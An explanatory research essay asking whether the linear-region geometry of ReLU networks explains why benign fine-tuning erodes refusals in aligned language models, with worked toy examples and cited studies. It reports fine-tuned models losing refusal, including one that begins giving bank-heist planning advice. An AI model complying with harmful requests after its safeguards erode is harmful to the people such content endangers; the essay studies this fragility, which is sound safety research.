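# Can the geometry of linear regions explain why small weight changes break a model's safety behaviour?

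## What linear regions are and what safety fragility means

A linear region of a neural network is a set of inputs on which the network applies a single affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector. Networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common kind of artificial neuron, divide their input space into many such regions, generally with a different affine map in each. Developers train chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to refuse harmful requests. Safety fragility means that small later changes to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can weaken these refusals. The geometry of linear regions could explain this fragility if refusal depended on which region a request falls in, because a small weight change might then shift the region's border and leave the request in a region where the model complies.

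### Gates, regions and a toy network

A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs x and adds a constant to get its pre-activation, w·x + c. It outputs the pre-activation if that is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(u) = max(u, 0). The unit has a gate, which is on when the pre-activation is positive and off otherwise. An input's activation pattern is the list of every unit's gate state for that input. A gate flip is a change in one gate's state, caused by a new input or new weights.

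Once the gates are fixed, nothing nonlinear remains. A unit that is on passes w·x + c through unchanged, and a unit that is off contributes nothing. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, write the gates of a layer as a diagonal matrix D, with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Take a network with one hidden layer, whose weights are W1 and constants c1, and an output with weights W2 and constant c2. Its output is W2 D (W1 x + c1) + c2. Multiplied out, on region r this is

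f(x) = A_r x + b_r, where A_r = W2 D W1 and b_r = W2 D c1 + c2.

Every input with the same activation pattern has the same D, and so the same A_r and b_r. Additional layers only add more factors of the same form.

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to work through by hand:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- s = 2 h1 − h2 − 0.5

The network refuses if the score s is positive and complies otherwise. The gate of h1 switches at the line x1 + x2 = 1, and the gate of h2 switches at the line x1 = x2. These two lines are the region boundaries, where some unit's pre-activation is zero. They cross at right angles at (0.5, 0.5) and divide the plane into four wedges.

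| Wedge | h1 | h2 | Score s | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | on | on | x1 + 3 x2 − 2.5 | refuses if x1 + 3 x2 > 2.5 |
| Top | on | off | 2 x1 + 2 x2 − 2.5 | refuses if x1 + x2 > 1.25 |
| Bottom | off | on | −x1 + x2 − 0.5 | always complies |
| Left | off | off | −0.5 | always complies |

Substituting both pre-activations gives the formula for the right wedge: 2(x1 + x2 − 1) − (x1 − x2) − 0.5 = x1 + 3 x2 − 2.5. The input (1, 0.6) lies in this wedge and has a score of 1 + 1.8 − 2.5 = 0.3, so the network refuses it.

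Neighbouring formulas give the same output on the boundary between their regions. On the diagonal x1 = x2, for example, the right and top wedges both give s = 4 x1 − 2.5. This holds for every ReLU network because its output is continuous, so the slope can change when an input crosses a region boundary, but the output doesn't jump.

### Region boundaries are not the decision boundary

The decision boundary is the set of points where the behaviour switches, here s = 0. It runs down from the upper left along x1 + x2 = 1.25, bends at (0.625, 0.625) on the diagonal, and continues to the lower right along x1 + 3 x2 = 2.5. It passes through the interior of two regions and touches a region boundary only at the point where it bends.

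So the activation pattern does not determine whether the network refuses. The inputs (1, 0.6) and (1, 0.4) have both gates on and go through the same affine map, but the network refuses the first, which scores 0.3, and complies with the second, which scores −0.3. It also refuses (0.6, 1), which scores 0.7 and lies in the top wedge, where the pattern is different. The input (1, 0.6) is about 0.1 from the decision boundary and almost 0.3 from the nearest region boundary, so the smallest change to it that produces compliance flips no gate.

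In deeper networks, the region boundaries bend. The trading firm Jane Street illustrates this on its blog for networks with two inputs. Each first-layer unit contributes a straight line. Each second-layer unit contributes a line made of straight segments, which bends wherever it meets a first-layer line because the affine map feeding the unit changes there. Decision boundaries bend for the same reason. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) shows a slice through the input space of a five-layer image network that tells Egyptian cats from tabbies. The decision boundary is a single flat sheet at the final layer, but it folds many times when traced back to the input through the four earlier layers.

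Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in the literature. Some researchers count activation patterns, which depend on how the network is built, and others count pieces of the function that the network computes. These counts can differ because two neighbouring patterns can yield the same affine map. In one example from Stargalla and colleagues, a network with two hidden layers of three units each has seven activation regions but only three affine pieces. All six definitions give four regions for the toy network. The distinction matters for fragility because a gate flip between two patterns that share an affine map does not change the output.

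### Where the view came from

Researchers began counting linear regions around 2014 to measure how complicated a function a network can represent. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) gave the general theory in *Mad Max*, which connects deep networks with splines, functions pieced together from simpler ones. ReLU(u) is the larger of two affine functions, u and 0. A layer of such units is therefore what they call a max-affine spline operator, and a large class of networks is a composition of these operators. For a given input x, the whole network reduces to A[x] x + B[x], where the matrix A[x] and the vector B[x] depend only on which region x is in.

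In a max-affine spline, the slopes and offsets of the pieces determine where they join, so any change to these parameters automatically redraws the partition. With an ordinary spline, the joins must be chosen separately. Balestriero and Baraniuk valued this property of max-affine splines for other reasons, but it is a candidate explanation for fragility because fine-tuning changes such parameters. However, most of the evidence in this tradition comes from image classifiers and small networks. Balestriero and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 survey that their analysis does not fully cover transformers, the architecture of language models, although the networks they study are building blocks of transformers.

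### What happens inside a language model

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. It writes an answer by choosing a token, appending it and repeating the process. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, which each layer then updates. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this changing vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream by a linear projection and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. In GPT-2 medium, a small older model, the stream has 1,024 dimensions and passes through 24 layers. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into one score per token in the vocabulary.

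Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (for multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information from the residual stream of one token to that of another, which is how the vector at the end of a request can come to reflect the whole request. The MLP processes each token's vector separately, and it has the same structure as the toy network. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write its output as

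y = Σ ReLU(x·k_i) v_i + b.

Each hidden unit i has a key vector k_i, which determines how strongly the unit activates on x, and a value vector v_i, which the unit adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Many versions also add a constant to x·k_i before the ReLU, including the one in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The toy unit h1 has the key (1, 1), the constant −1 and the value 2, while h2 has the key (1, −1) and the value −1. In a real model, each value is a vector as long as the residual stream rather than a single number.

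Geva and colleagues also gave a reason to think that activation patterns carry meaning. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model with 4,096 units per layer, collected the 25 text fragments that activated each key most, and had graduate students look for what the fragments shared. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. One key responded to text about television shows, another to sentences ending in a time range. For a typical input, between 10% and 50% of the units in a layer were on. By extension, some units, and so some regions, might correspond to harmful requests. But the experiment provides little evidence about inputs close to a region boundary, where a small change would switch a unit on or off, because the students saw only the fragments with the highest activations, which are far past the point where the unit turns on.

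The partition into linear regions is exact only for the piecewise-linear parts of a model. Attention and the smooth activations that many current models use instead of ReLU are not piecewise linear, so they make the partition inexact to some degree.

### Safety training, refusal and fine-tuning

A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it receives, harmful or not. Developers then train it further, usually with supervised fine-tuning on example answers followed by optimization for human preferences (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *When Safety Routing Breaks*). One method for the second step is direct preference optimization (DPO). Given pairs of answers to the same prompt, DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to the original model (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*).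 For safety, the examples pair harmful requests with refusals. Guo and colleagues built a set of 10,000 such examples, using GPT-4o to write the refusals.

Researchers measure the result as harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that a model answers, usually with another language model as the judge. Some papers report a similar figure called the attack success rate. Guo and colleagues use a quantity close to the toy score s, although no single unit in a language model corresponds to s. At the position where the answer begins, they take the highest score among tokens typical of a refusal and subtract the highest score among tokens typical of compliance. A positive margin indicates that the model leans towards refusal.

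Fine-tuning is simply more training, starting from finished weights. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for a weight change Δθ that minimizes

Σ −log p(a_i | s_i, u_i; θ + Δθ),

where θ stands for the aligned model's weights, and s_i, u_i and a_i are the system prompt, the user's message and the desired answer in example i. In benign fine-tuning none of the examples has harmful content. The objective then contains no term for refusal at all, neither for keeping it nor for removing it.

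Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which trains far fewer numbers. It freezes each original matrix W_0 and trains only a correction BA, the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one, so that the layer computes W_0 x + BAx. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries and a correction of rank 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers, while full fine-tuning would train 16.8 million. The rank limits the directions in which a matrix can change, but does not by itself limit how far the matrix moves in those directions.

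### The puzzle

Training a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals while leaving most of its general ability intact. Qi and colleagues first showed this loss of refusal in 2023, on Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it still occurs. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 84 of 138 benign fine-tunes raised harmful compliance by at least ten percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses to explain how to rob a bank, but after 200 LoRA steps on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, its answer opens with advice on planning the heist. It still refuses if the same amount of training uses school mathematics problems instead. Guo and colleagues measured both refusal and general ability in the same model. LoRA training on 5,000 Alpaca examples raised the attack success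 rate from 6.2% to 44.8%, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 65.3%. Full fine-tuning is less selective, and in their runs it reduced general ability much more than LoRA did.

Linear regions could help explain this fragility in two ways. The first is that the inputs a model refuses might occupy particular regions, so that all or part of the activation pattern marks a request as one to decline. This is partly true of the toy network, where two regions contain no refusals and the other two contain both refused and accepted requests.

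The other question is whether fine-tuning removes refusal by moving region boundaries. A weight change can do that, but it can also alter the affine map inside a region without flipping any gate, and the two are easy to confuse from the model's answers alone. In their LoRA runs, Cao and colleagues trained only the attention matrices. The MLP key vectors stayed fixed, so each MLP layer's region boundaries did not move in the space of that layer's inputs. Gates could still flip, because altered attention sends a different vector into the layer. In the input space of the whole network, that counts as a moved boundary. Anyone who attributes lost refusals to moving boundaries therefore has to specify the space in which they move.

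## How many linear regions a network has

Shifts in region boundaries can explain lost refusals only if some boundaries lie close to the requests that a model used to refuse. How close they lie depends on how many there are. Most research has studied a related number, the number of regions. The maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth. Ordinary networks have far fewer, but a typical input is still very close to a boundary.

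### One layer

In a layer with d inputs and n ReLU units, each unit contributes one region boundary. This is a hyperplane, which means a line if d = 2, a plane if d = 3 and a flat surface of d − 1 dimensions in general. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, use a 1975 theorem by Zaslavsky, by which n hyperplanes divide the space into at most

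R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. The hyperplanes reach this maximum when they are in general position. In the plane, that means that no two lines are parallel and no three meet at one point.

The toy network has two units and two inputs, so it has 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 regions. Ten units would give 1 + 10 + 45 = 56. When the lines are drawn one at a time, the k-th line crosses the k − 1 earlier ones, which cut it into k pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. Ten lines therefore add 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 regions to the original one.

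If a layer has at least as many inputs as units, the formula gives 2^n, so every combination of gates can occur. With fewer inputs, some combinations are impossible. For example, an MLP layer in a language model with several billion parameters might have 4,096 inputs and 14,336 units. If all its gates are hard ReLU gates, at most about 2^12,367 of the 2^14,336 conceivable activation patterns can occur, which is still a number with more than 3,700 digits. The actual number can be lower because the hyperplanes may not be in general position. In a layer without added constants, for example, they all pass through the origin.

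Ten trillion training tokens, by comparison, are only about 2^43. Almost all of the possible regions in such a layer would contain no text the model has ever processed, so we can learn little about the regions around actual requests from the total number of regions.

For a single layer, the number of regions also hardly depends on the weights. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) points out that randomly chosen hyperplanes are in general position, so practically every choice of weights and constants gives the same number of regions. Fine-tuning could turn every refusal of a one-layer network into compliance without changing that number.

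### Folding and the maximum for deep networks

Additional layers can multiply the number of regions by folding the input space. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, give an example with one input between 0 and 1 and two units per layer:

h(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2).

This function rises from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. It folds the interval in half, so x = 0.3 and x = 0.7 both give 0.6, and later layers process them identically. A second copy of the layer adds bends where h(x) = 0.5, which is at x = 0.25 and x = 0.75. The two layers together have four linear pieces, and each further copy doubles the number. Ten layers with 20 units in total produce 1,024 pieces, while 20 units in one layer produce at most 21.

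Montúfar and colleagues extended the idea to any number of inputs. With suitable weights, a network with d inputs and L layers of n units each has at least

⌊n/d⌋^(d(L−1)) · R(n, d)

regions, where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. For two inputs and three layers of ten units, that is 5^4 × 56 = 35,000. A single layer of 30 units has at most 466. On the other side, no network with N units can have more than 2^N regions, because there are only that many activation patterns. Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, proved a tighter upper bound, which grows like n^(dL) and so matches the growth of the folding construction. Depth appears in the exponent, while width appears only in the base. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) carries the folding construction over to an idealized, piecewise-linear transformer and derives bounds on how its region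 count grows with the length of the text.

These maxima require carefully chosen weights. Montúfar and colleagues argue that a sufficiently small weight change never lowers the number of regions, since every region has some volume and cannot vanish at once. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights of a similar folding network, and most of the structure disappeared. The two results are compatible because the regions can be very narrow. If 1,024 pieces share an interval of length 1, each is about 0.001 wide, so a "sufficiently small" change has to be very small.

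### What ordinary networks have

Hanin and Rolnick proved that for random weights, which is where training starts, the average number of regions along a line through input space is proportional to the number of units, however many layers these units form. A unit adds many regions only if its pre-activation crosses zero many times along the line, switching the unit on and off. With ordinary random weights this rarely happens, and each unit adds roughly a constant number of regions. The result depends on the weights being ordinary. Raghu and colleagues observed that the number of regions grew exponentially with depth in random networks of another type of unit, hard tanh, at a rate that depended on the scale of the initial weights.

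A random network with d inputs has, on average, at most (TN)^d / d! regions per unit of volume, where N is the number of units and T is a constant that depends on how the weights are distributed. Depth does not appear in this bound. A single layer of N units has about N^d / d! regions when N is much larger than d, so a deep random network should have about as many regions as a shallow one of the same size. Petersen and Zech drew two random networks with two inputs each. The one with two layers of ten units had 114 regions, and the one with five layers of five units had 110. With the best weights, these networks would have had at least 1,400 and 4,096 regions, according to the formula of Montúfar and colleagues.

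Training changed the number of regions little in Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, which used small networks trained to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Along lines through the origin and a training image, the number dipped early and then recovered, staying close to the number of units, N, over 20 epochs (passes through the data). In two-dimensional slices, it stayed near N²/2 throughout training. It also changed little when the networks had to memorize random labels, even though more regions would have helped with that task.

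Few regions compared with the maximum does not mean that boundaries are far away. The distance from an input x to the nearest region boundary is

min over all units of |z(x)| / ‖∇z(x)‖,

where z is the unit's pre-activation and ∇z its gradient with respect to the input. For the toy input (1, 0.6), the two units give 0.6/√2 ≈ 0.42 and 0.4/√2 ≈ 0.28, so the nearest boundary is 0.28 away. Hanin and Rolnick proved that at random weights the average distance is at least a constant divided by N. They then measured it at 10,000 points for each of several MNIST networks and found values between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training. In a network with 1,000 units, that is roughly 0.0004 to 0.0015.

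They suggest that this distance is a rough lower limit on how far an input has to move before its classification changes, because two inputs in the same region probably get the same label. The toy network is an exception, since (1, 0.6) is closer to the decision boundary than to any region boundary. The limit becomes more plausible as N grows and region boundaries get closer to each input, but an input can then also cross many of them without any change in behaviour.

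### Counting regions exactly

Nobody can count the regions of a network of practical size. Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting them is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, under all six definitions of a region. This makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The simple formula for one layer is consistent with this proof because it is exact only for hyperplanes in general position, while the hard cases are special arrangements in which many hyperplanes intersect in the same places. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-hard, and under standard assumptions no fast algorithm can estimate the number of regions to within an exponential factor.

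The six definitions always rank in the same order by count, from activation patterns (highest) to distinct affine pieces (lowest). In practice, the choice of definition may matter less than the examples suggest, because most activation patterns have their own affine map for almost all weights, as Hanin and Rolnick showed.

The tool *SplineCam* computes every region and the decision boundary exactly within a polygonal two-dimensional slice of the input space. It divides the slice along the first layer's boundaries and works out the affine map in each piece. It then uses that map to project the second layer's boundaries back onto the piece, and continues through the layers. Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) report that it found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds for a single random layer of 1,000 units with about 8,000 inputs. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters,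 it needed about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions. The slice leaves out thousands of other directions in which an input might be close to a boundary.

Describing how regions fit together is easier than counting them. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) call two regions neighbours if they share a face, so that crossing from one to the other flips exactly one gate. They proved that for almost all weights, a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, where d is the number of input dimensions, regardless of the network's width and depth. For an input of 4,096 dimensions, the average is at most 8,192.

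Gaines and Bi also listed every region of some small trained networks. Those with five inputs and four layers of 16 units had about 5 million regions. Each region had 9.8 neighbours on average, just under the limit on that average of 2d, or 10, where d is the number of inputs. The two regions furthest apart were only about 71 crossings away from each other. In networks trained on real data, regions containing training points tended to have more than 2d neighbours, so the average over all regions understates how many single gate flips are available around real inputs. Even some small networks had too many regions to count exactly. For two layers of 64 units reading a ten-dimensional representation of images, Gaines and Bi stopped the search after 8 million regions.

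### Trained networks and harder tasks

In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks use more linear regions for harder tasks. They trained networks with two inputs and three layers of 32 units to reproduce random labels on points scattered at random in a square, using more points to make the task harder. They then counted every region in the square exactly and averaged the counts over five runs. Before training, the networks had about 1,150 regions in the square, although suitable weights could produce more than 34 million over the whole plane.

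| Training points | Regions after 10 epochs | Regions after 10,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 938 | 1,950 |
| 500 | 949 | 3,929 |
| 1,000 | 1,030 | 2,774 |
| 2,000 | 824 | 1,502 |
| 5,000 | 796 | 452 |
| 10,000 | 838 | 68 |

The number of linear regions first rises as the task gets harder, then falls sharply. With 10,000 points, the network also failed to form a useful decision boundary, so the low count seems to reflect failed training rather than an efficient solution. The size of the drop also depends on the training method. With 5,000 points, a different optimizer left 962 regions instead of 452. With three inputs, the decline was milder, from about 12,700 regions to 6,200 after 100 epochs on 100,000 points.

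These results differ from the stable counts Hanin and Rolnick reported, and the length of training may be part of the reason. After ten epochs, all six counts in the table were still fairly close to their starting values.

Humayun and colleagues saw the opposite pattern in a task that their network could learn. They trained the same architecture on a simple outline and on a convoluted one, and the network trained on the convoluted one had many more regions. A network can therefore have few regions either when its task is easy or when it fails to learn a hard one.

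### What a count says about behaviour

The number of linear regions does not measure what the affine map in each region outputs. If the last constant in the toy network changes from −0.5 to −0.9, every score falls by 0.4. The input (1, 0.6) then scores −0.1 instead of 0.3, so the network complies instead of refusing. Neither region boundary moves, and no gate flips for any input. Two networks can therefore have identical partitions but refuse different requests.

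Counting regions has the same weakness in large image classifiers. In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022), Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks of increasing width on small images, a fifth of which had wrong labels. Along lines in input space, they measured the density of regions and how far the network's output departed from a straight line between its values at the two ends. The second measure depends on the slopes of the pieces as well as their number. Density rose steadily with width, but the departure from a straight line first rose and then fell, closely following the error on new images once the networks were large enough to fit their training data. The widest networks had the most regions but behaved more smoothly than some smaller ones, because many neighbouring regions had nearly the same affine map. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU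 Neural Networks* (2026) likewise warns that counts can overstate how nonlinear a trained network effectively is.

The total number of regions matters less for fragility than the density of boundaries near actual requests (called local complexity) and how much the output changes when a gate flips. The counting results do imply that gate flips must be extremely common. A change Δw in a unit's weights and Δc in its constant shifts its pre-activation by Δw·x + Δc, and the gate flips if this shift carries the pre-activation across zero. With thousands of units, some pre-activations are always close to zero.

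Even small weight changes flip many gates. If the pre-activations in the layer with 14,336 units follow a normal distribution around zero for some token, and fine-tuning shifts each one independently by a random amount, typically 1% of their spread, then roughly 0.3% of the gates flip, or about 46 in this layer for this token. A shift ten times smaller would still flip four or five. Fine-tuning on almost any data will therefore flip gates on nearly every request, whether or not the model still refuses, so finding flipped gates in a model that has stopped refusing is not evidence that the flips caused the change.

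## What a small weight change does to regions and outputs

A weight change affects a network's output in two ways. It alters the affine map that applies while every gate keeps its state, and it flips some gates, which puts the input under a different map. If the change is small and confined to one layer, altering the map usually affects the output much more than the flips do, even when many gates flip. A model can therefore stop refusing a request without any region boundary crossing it. The gap between the two effects shrinks as the weight change grows, and full training, which is a very large change, reshapes the gates thoroughly.

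### When a gate flips

Suppose a weight change shifts a unit's pre-activation from z to z' = z + Δz. The gate flips if z and z' have opposite signs, so Δz must have the opposite sign to z and be larger in size than |z|, the unit's margin. For an unchanged input x, the shift is Δw·x + Δc, as in the previous section, so its size is at most ‖Δw‖ ‖x‖ + |Δc|. A unit with a large margin therefore keeps its gate state under every small change. For the input (1, 0.6), the toy unit h2 has a pre-activation of 0.4. Its gate flips if its constant falls by more than 0.4, but no increase can flip it.

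Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, bounded the share of units with pre-activations near zero in a layer with random weights and inputs of length 1. Each pre-activation z in such a layer follows a standard normal distribution. If each weight vector moves by at most R, only units with |z| < R can flip, and on average these make up at most 2R/√(2π) of the layer, or about 0.8R. Moving every weight vector by 0.01 can therefore flip at most about 0.8% of the units on average.

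In a deeper layer, the unit reads a vector h that earlier layers compute, and h may change as well:

Δz = Δw·h + Δc + w'·Δh.

Because of the last term, a gate can flip even though the unit's own weights stay fixed. For example, a second-layer unit g = ReLU(h1 − 0.5) added to the toy network has its boundary at h1 = 0.5. In the input space, this boundary is the line x1 + x2 = 1.5, so g is on at (1, 0.6). If the constant in h1 changes from −1 to −1.2, the boundary stays at h1 = 0.5 but moves to x1 + x2 = 1.7 in the input space, and g turns off at that point.

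This happens in a language model when fine-tuning changes only the attention matrices, as in the LoRA runs of Cao and colleagues. *What Should We Freeze?* (2026) compares the problem across architectures. In a convolutional image network, an engineer can cut the connections from trainable units to frozen ones, and the frozen units then respond to a given input as before. In a transformer, every layer reads from the shared residual stream, so the inputs to a layer's units can still change when its weights are frozen.

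### The map term and the gate term

Leaving out the added constant, the output of a ReLU layer is V D z, where the columns of V are the units' value vectors, D is the diagonal matrix of gates and z lists the pre-activations. After a weight change, the output differs by

V'D'z' − VDz = (V'Dz' − VDz) + V'(D' − D)z'.

The bracket is the map term, the change that would result if every gate kept its old state. The rest is the gate term, and only flipped units contribute to it. Each flipped unit contributes v'|z'|, because a unit that turns off has a negative z' and contributes −v'z', while a unit that turns on has a positive z' and contributes v'z'.

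This contribution is small because the unit's output is zero at the moment its gate flips. The first |z| of the shift only brings the pre-activation to zero, so |z'| = |Δz| − |z|, which is at most |Δz|. A flipped unit therefore adds at most |Δz| times the length of v'.

Now take a layer of n units in which no pre-activation shifts by more than ε. Suppose also that the density of pre-activations near zero is at most ρ, so that at most 2ρε of the units lie within ε of zero. Then at most 2ρεn units flip, each adds at most ε times the length of its value vector, and the gate term is at most

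2ρnε² · (length of the longest value vector).

Every unit that was on contributes to the map term in proportion to its shift, so the term grows in proportion to ε. Halving the weight change halves the map term but cuts the bound on the gate term to a quarter, because the map term is first order in the change and the gate term is second order.

In the previous section, a random shift of 1% of the spread flipped about 46 gates in a layer with 14,336 units. The table extends that calculation to larger shifts. The third column adds up the sizes of the individual contributions to each term. The fourth compares the lengths of the two resulting vectors, assuming the value vectors point in random directions, so that contributions partly cancel.

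| Typical shift, relative to the spread of pre-activations | Gates that flip | Gate term relative to map term, summed sizes | Gate term relative to map term, random value vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 7% |
| 10% | 3% | 5% | 21% |
| 20% | 6% | 10% | 29% |
| New pre-activations unrelated to the old | 50% | 71% | 71% |

Cancellation narrows the gap between the map term and the gate term because the map term has far more contributions to cancel. The gate term is still smaller in every row.

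The argument depends on three premises that can fail. First, pre-activations must not cluster near zero, or ρ becomes large. Second, there must be many units, because a single unit almost exactly on its boundary can contribute nearly its whole shift through the gate term. Third, the map term must not vanish in the direction that affects refusal. If fine-tuning shifts the active units in ways that leave refusal unchanged, the flips could still determine whether the model refuses.

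### Losing refusal in the toy network

At (1, 0.6), the toy network has the pre-activations 0.6 and 0.4 and a score of 0.3. Three single changes have quite different effects.

Reducing the output weight of h1 from 2 to 1.4 gives a score of 0.84 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.06, so the network now complies. As with the lowered final constant in the previous section, no gate flips for any input.

Lowering the constant c in h1 does move a boundary. While h1 is on, the score for the request at (1, 0.6) is 2(1.6 + c) − 0.9, which reaches zero at c = −1.15. The boundary reaches the request only at c = −1.6, where h1 turns off. The model therefore stops refusing the request after a quarter of the change in c needed to move the boundary that far.

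Lowering the constant in h2 from 0 to −0.5 flips a gate, but the model still refuses. The pre-activation of h2 falls from 0.4 to −0.1, the unit turns off, and the score rises from 0.3 to 0.7. This 0.4 increase is the sum of +0.5 from the map term and −0.1 from the gate term.

A flipped unit always adds v'|z'| to the score, so the gate term has the same sign as the unit's output weight v'. The output weight of h1 is positive, so flipping h1 can only make the score higher than it would be with the old gates. If the constant in h1 falls to −1.7, the score would be −1.1 with the old gates but is actually −0.9, so the flip slightly reduces the loss of refusal.

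Flipping h2 can remove refusal, but it takes a larger weight change. For the input (0.6, 1), h2 is off with a pre-activation of −0.4, and the score is 0.7. If the constant in h2 rises by 1.2, the unit turns on with a pre-activation of 0.8, and the score drops to −0.1. The map term is zero here, so the whole drop comes from the gate term. Lowering the constant in h1 by just over 0.35 would remove the same refusal without a flip.

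### Deeper networks and larger changes

In a network with several layers, a change in one layer shifts the pre-activations in all later ones, and any gates that flip there alter how the network passes on the earlier change. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) analysed this for very wide networks with random weights in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*. They measured the weight change by ω, the most it can stretch a vector of length 1. In a network with L layers of m units, the number of gates that flip per layer is at most of order mω^(2/3)L. A first-order approximation of the output has an error at most of order L³ω^(4/3)√m, ignoring logarithmic factors.

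The bound on the remainder therefore shrinks with the 4/3 power of the change's size rather than the square, so halving the change cuts the bound by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 4. The exponent is lower because the bound covers every change of a given size, including one chosen to flip the units closest to zero. If the margins of these units increase in even steps, flipping the k closest takes shifts proportional to 1, 2, …, k. The squared length of such a change grows like k³, so a change of length ω can flip a number of units proportional to ω^(2/3). There is no obvious reason why fine-tuning would target units with small margins, but its changes are not random either.

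Allen-Zhu and colleagues also found that the training loss of a ReLU network is only "semi-smooth". After a small weight change, a smooth loss differs from the gradient's linear approximation by a second-order term. Their bound for ReLU networks adds a first-order term, because the gradient jumps when gates flip. This term matters less as the network gets wider, but they acknowledge that the widths their proofs require may be far from practical.

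*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compares a language model's activation vectors before and after fine-tuning on four tasks. Their cosine similarity stayed above 0.96 throughout, and in layer 22 it was 0.980 after training on the safety dataset WildJailbreak. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.98 differ by about 20% of that length. If the key vectors pointed in random directions and had no constants, a shift of this size would flip about 6% of the gates, as in the third row of the table. The gate term would then no longer be negligible, at roughly 10% to 30% of the size of the map term.

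The same experiments illustrate how strongly thresholds can amplify small shifts. The researchers also passed the activations through sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite an activation vector as a short list of active features. On school mathematics problems, the similarity of these lists in layer 22 fell from 0.793 after 400 steps to 0.708 after 2,000, while the activation vectors remained closely aligned. But sparse autoencoder features are not the model's own gates, and a changed feature list does not show that the model's output changed.

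### Editing the maps while holding the regions fixed

In an ordinary ReLU network, a hidden-layer weight affects both the slopes of the linear pieces and the borders between them. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one input and three hidden units. Doubling a single weight changes the slope of one linear piece and moves its border from x = 1 to x = 0.5. They call this coupling, and it makes repairing a network difficult because the way an edit affects the output for a given input changes abruptly whenever that input ends up in another region.

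Their solution is a decoupled network, which has two copies of the weights. The activation channel runs like the original network and determines which gates are on. The value channel computes the output, but each of its units takes its gate state from the matching unit in the activation channel, regardless of its own pre-activation. If the two copies are identical, the decoupled network gives the same outputs as the original.

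Editing only the value channel leaves every linear region where it was. Sotoudeh and Thakur also proved that the output for any input depends linearly on the weights of any one layer in the value channel. The smallest edit to a layer that corrects a given list of outputs can therefore be found by linear programming, which computers do efficiently. In their small example, the network outputs −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. They require an output between −1 and −0.8 at the first point and between −0.2 and 0 at the second. The smallest edit changes two weights, by 0.6 and about 1.13, and produces −0.8 and −0.2 without moving the regions.

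A value-channel edit has a map term and no gate term. The success of such repairs, which Sotoudeh and Thakur also carried out on image classifiers, shows that changing the maps alone can change a network's decisions. It does not show that fine-tuning works this way, since fine-tuning changes both roles of each weight together. Decoupling the roles also means that, after a value-channel edit, the maps of neighbouring regions generally no longer agree on their shared boundary, so the output can jump there.

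### Lazy training

Networks can learn a task while almost all their gates keep their initial states. Du and colleagues studied a network with one hidden layer of m units, random initial weights and n training examples, in which only the hidden weights change. They proved that if m is large enough, gradient descent fits every training label while each unit's weight vector moves no further than a distance proportional to 1/√m. Making the layer four times as wide halves this limit. Each unit in a wider layer needs to contribute less to the fit, so its weights move less and a smaller share of pre-activations cross zero.

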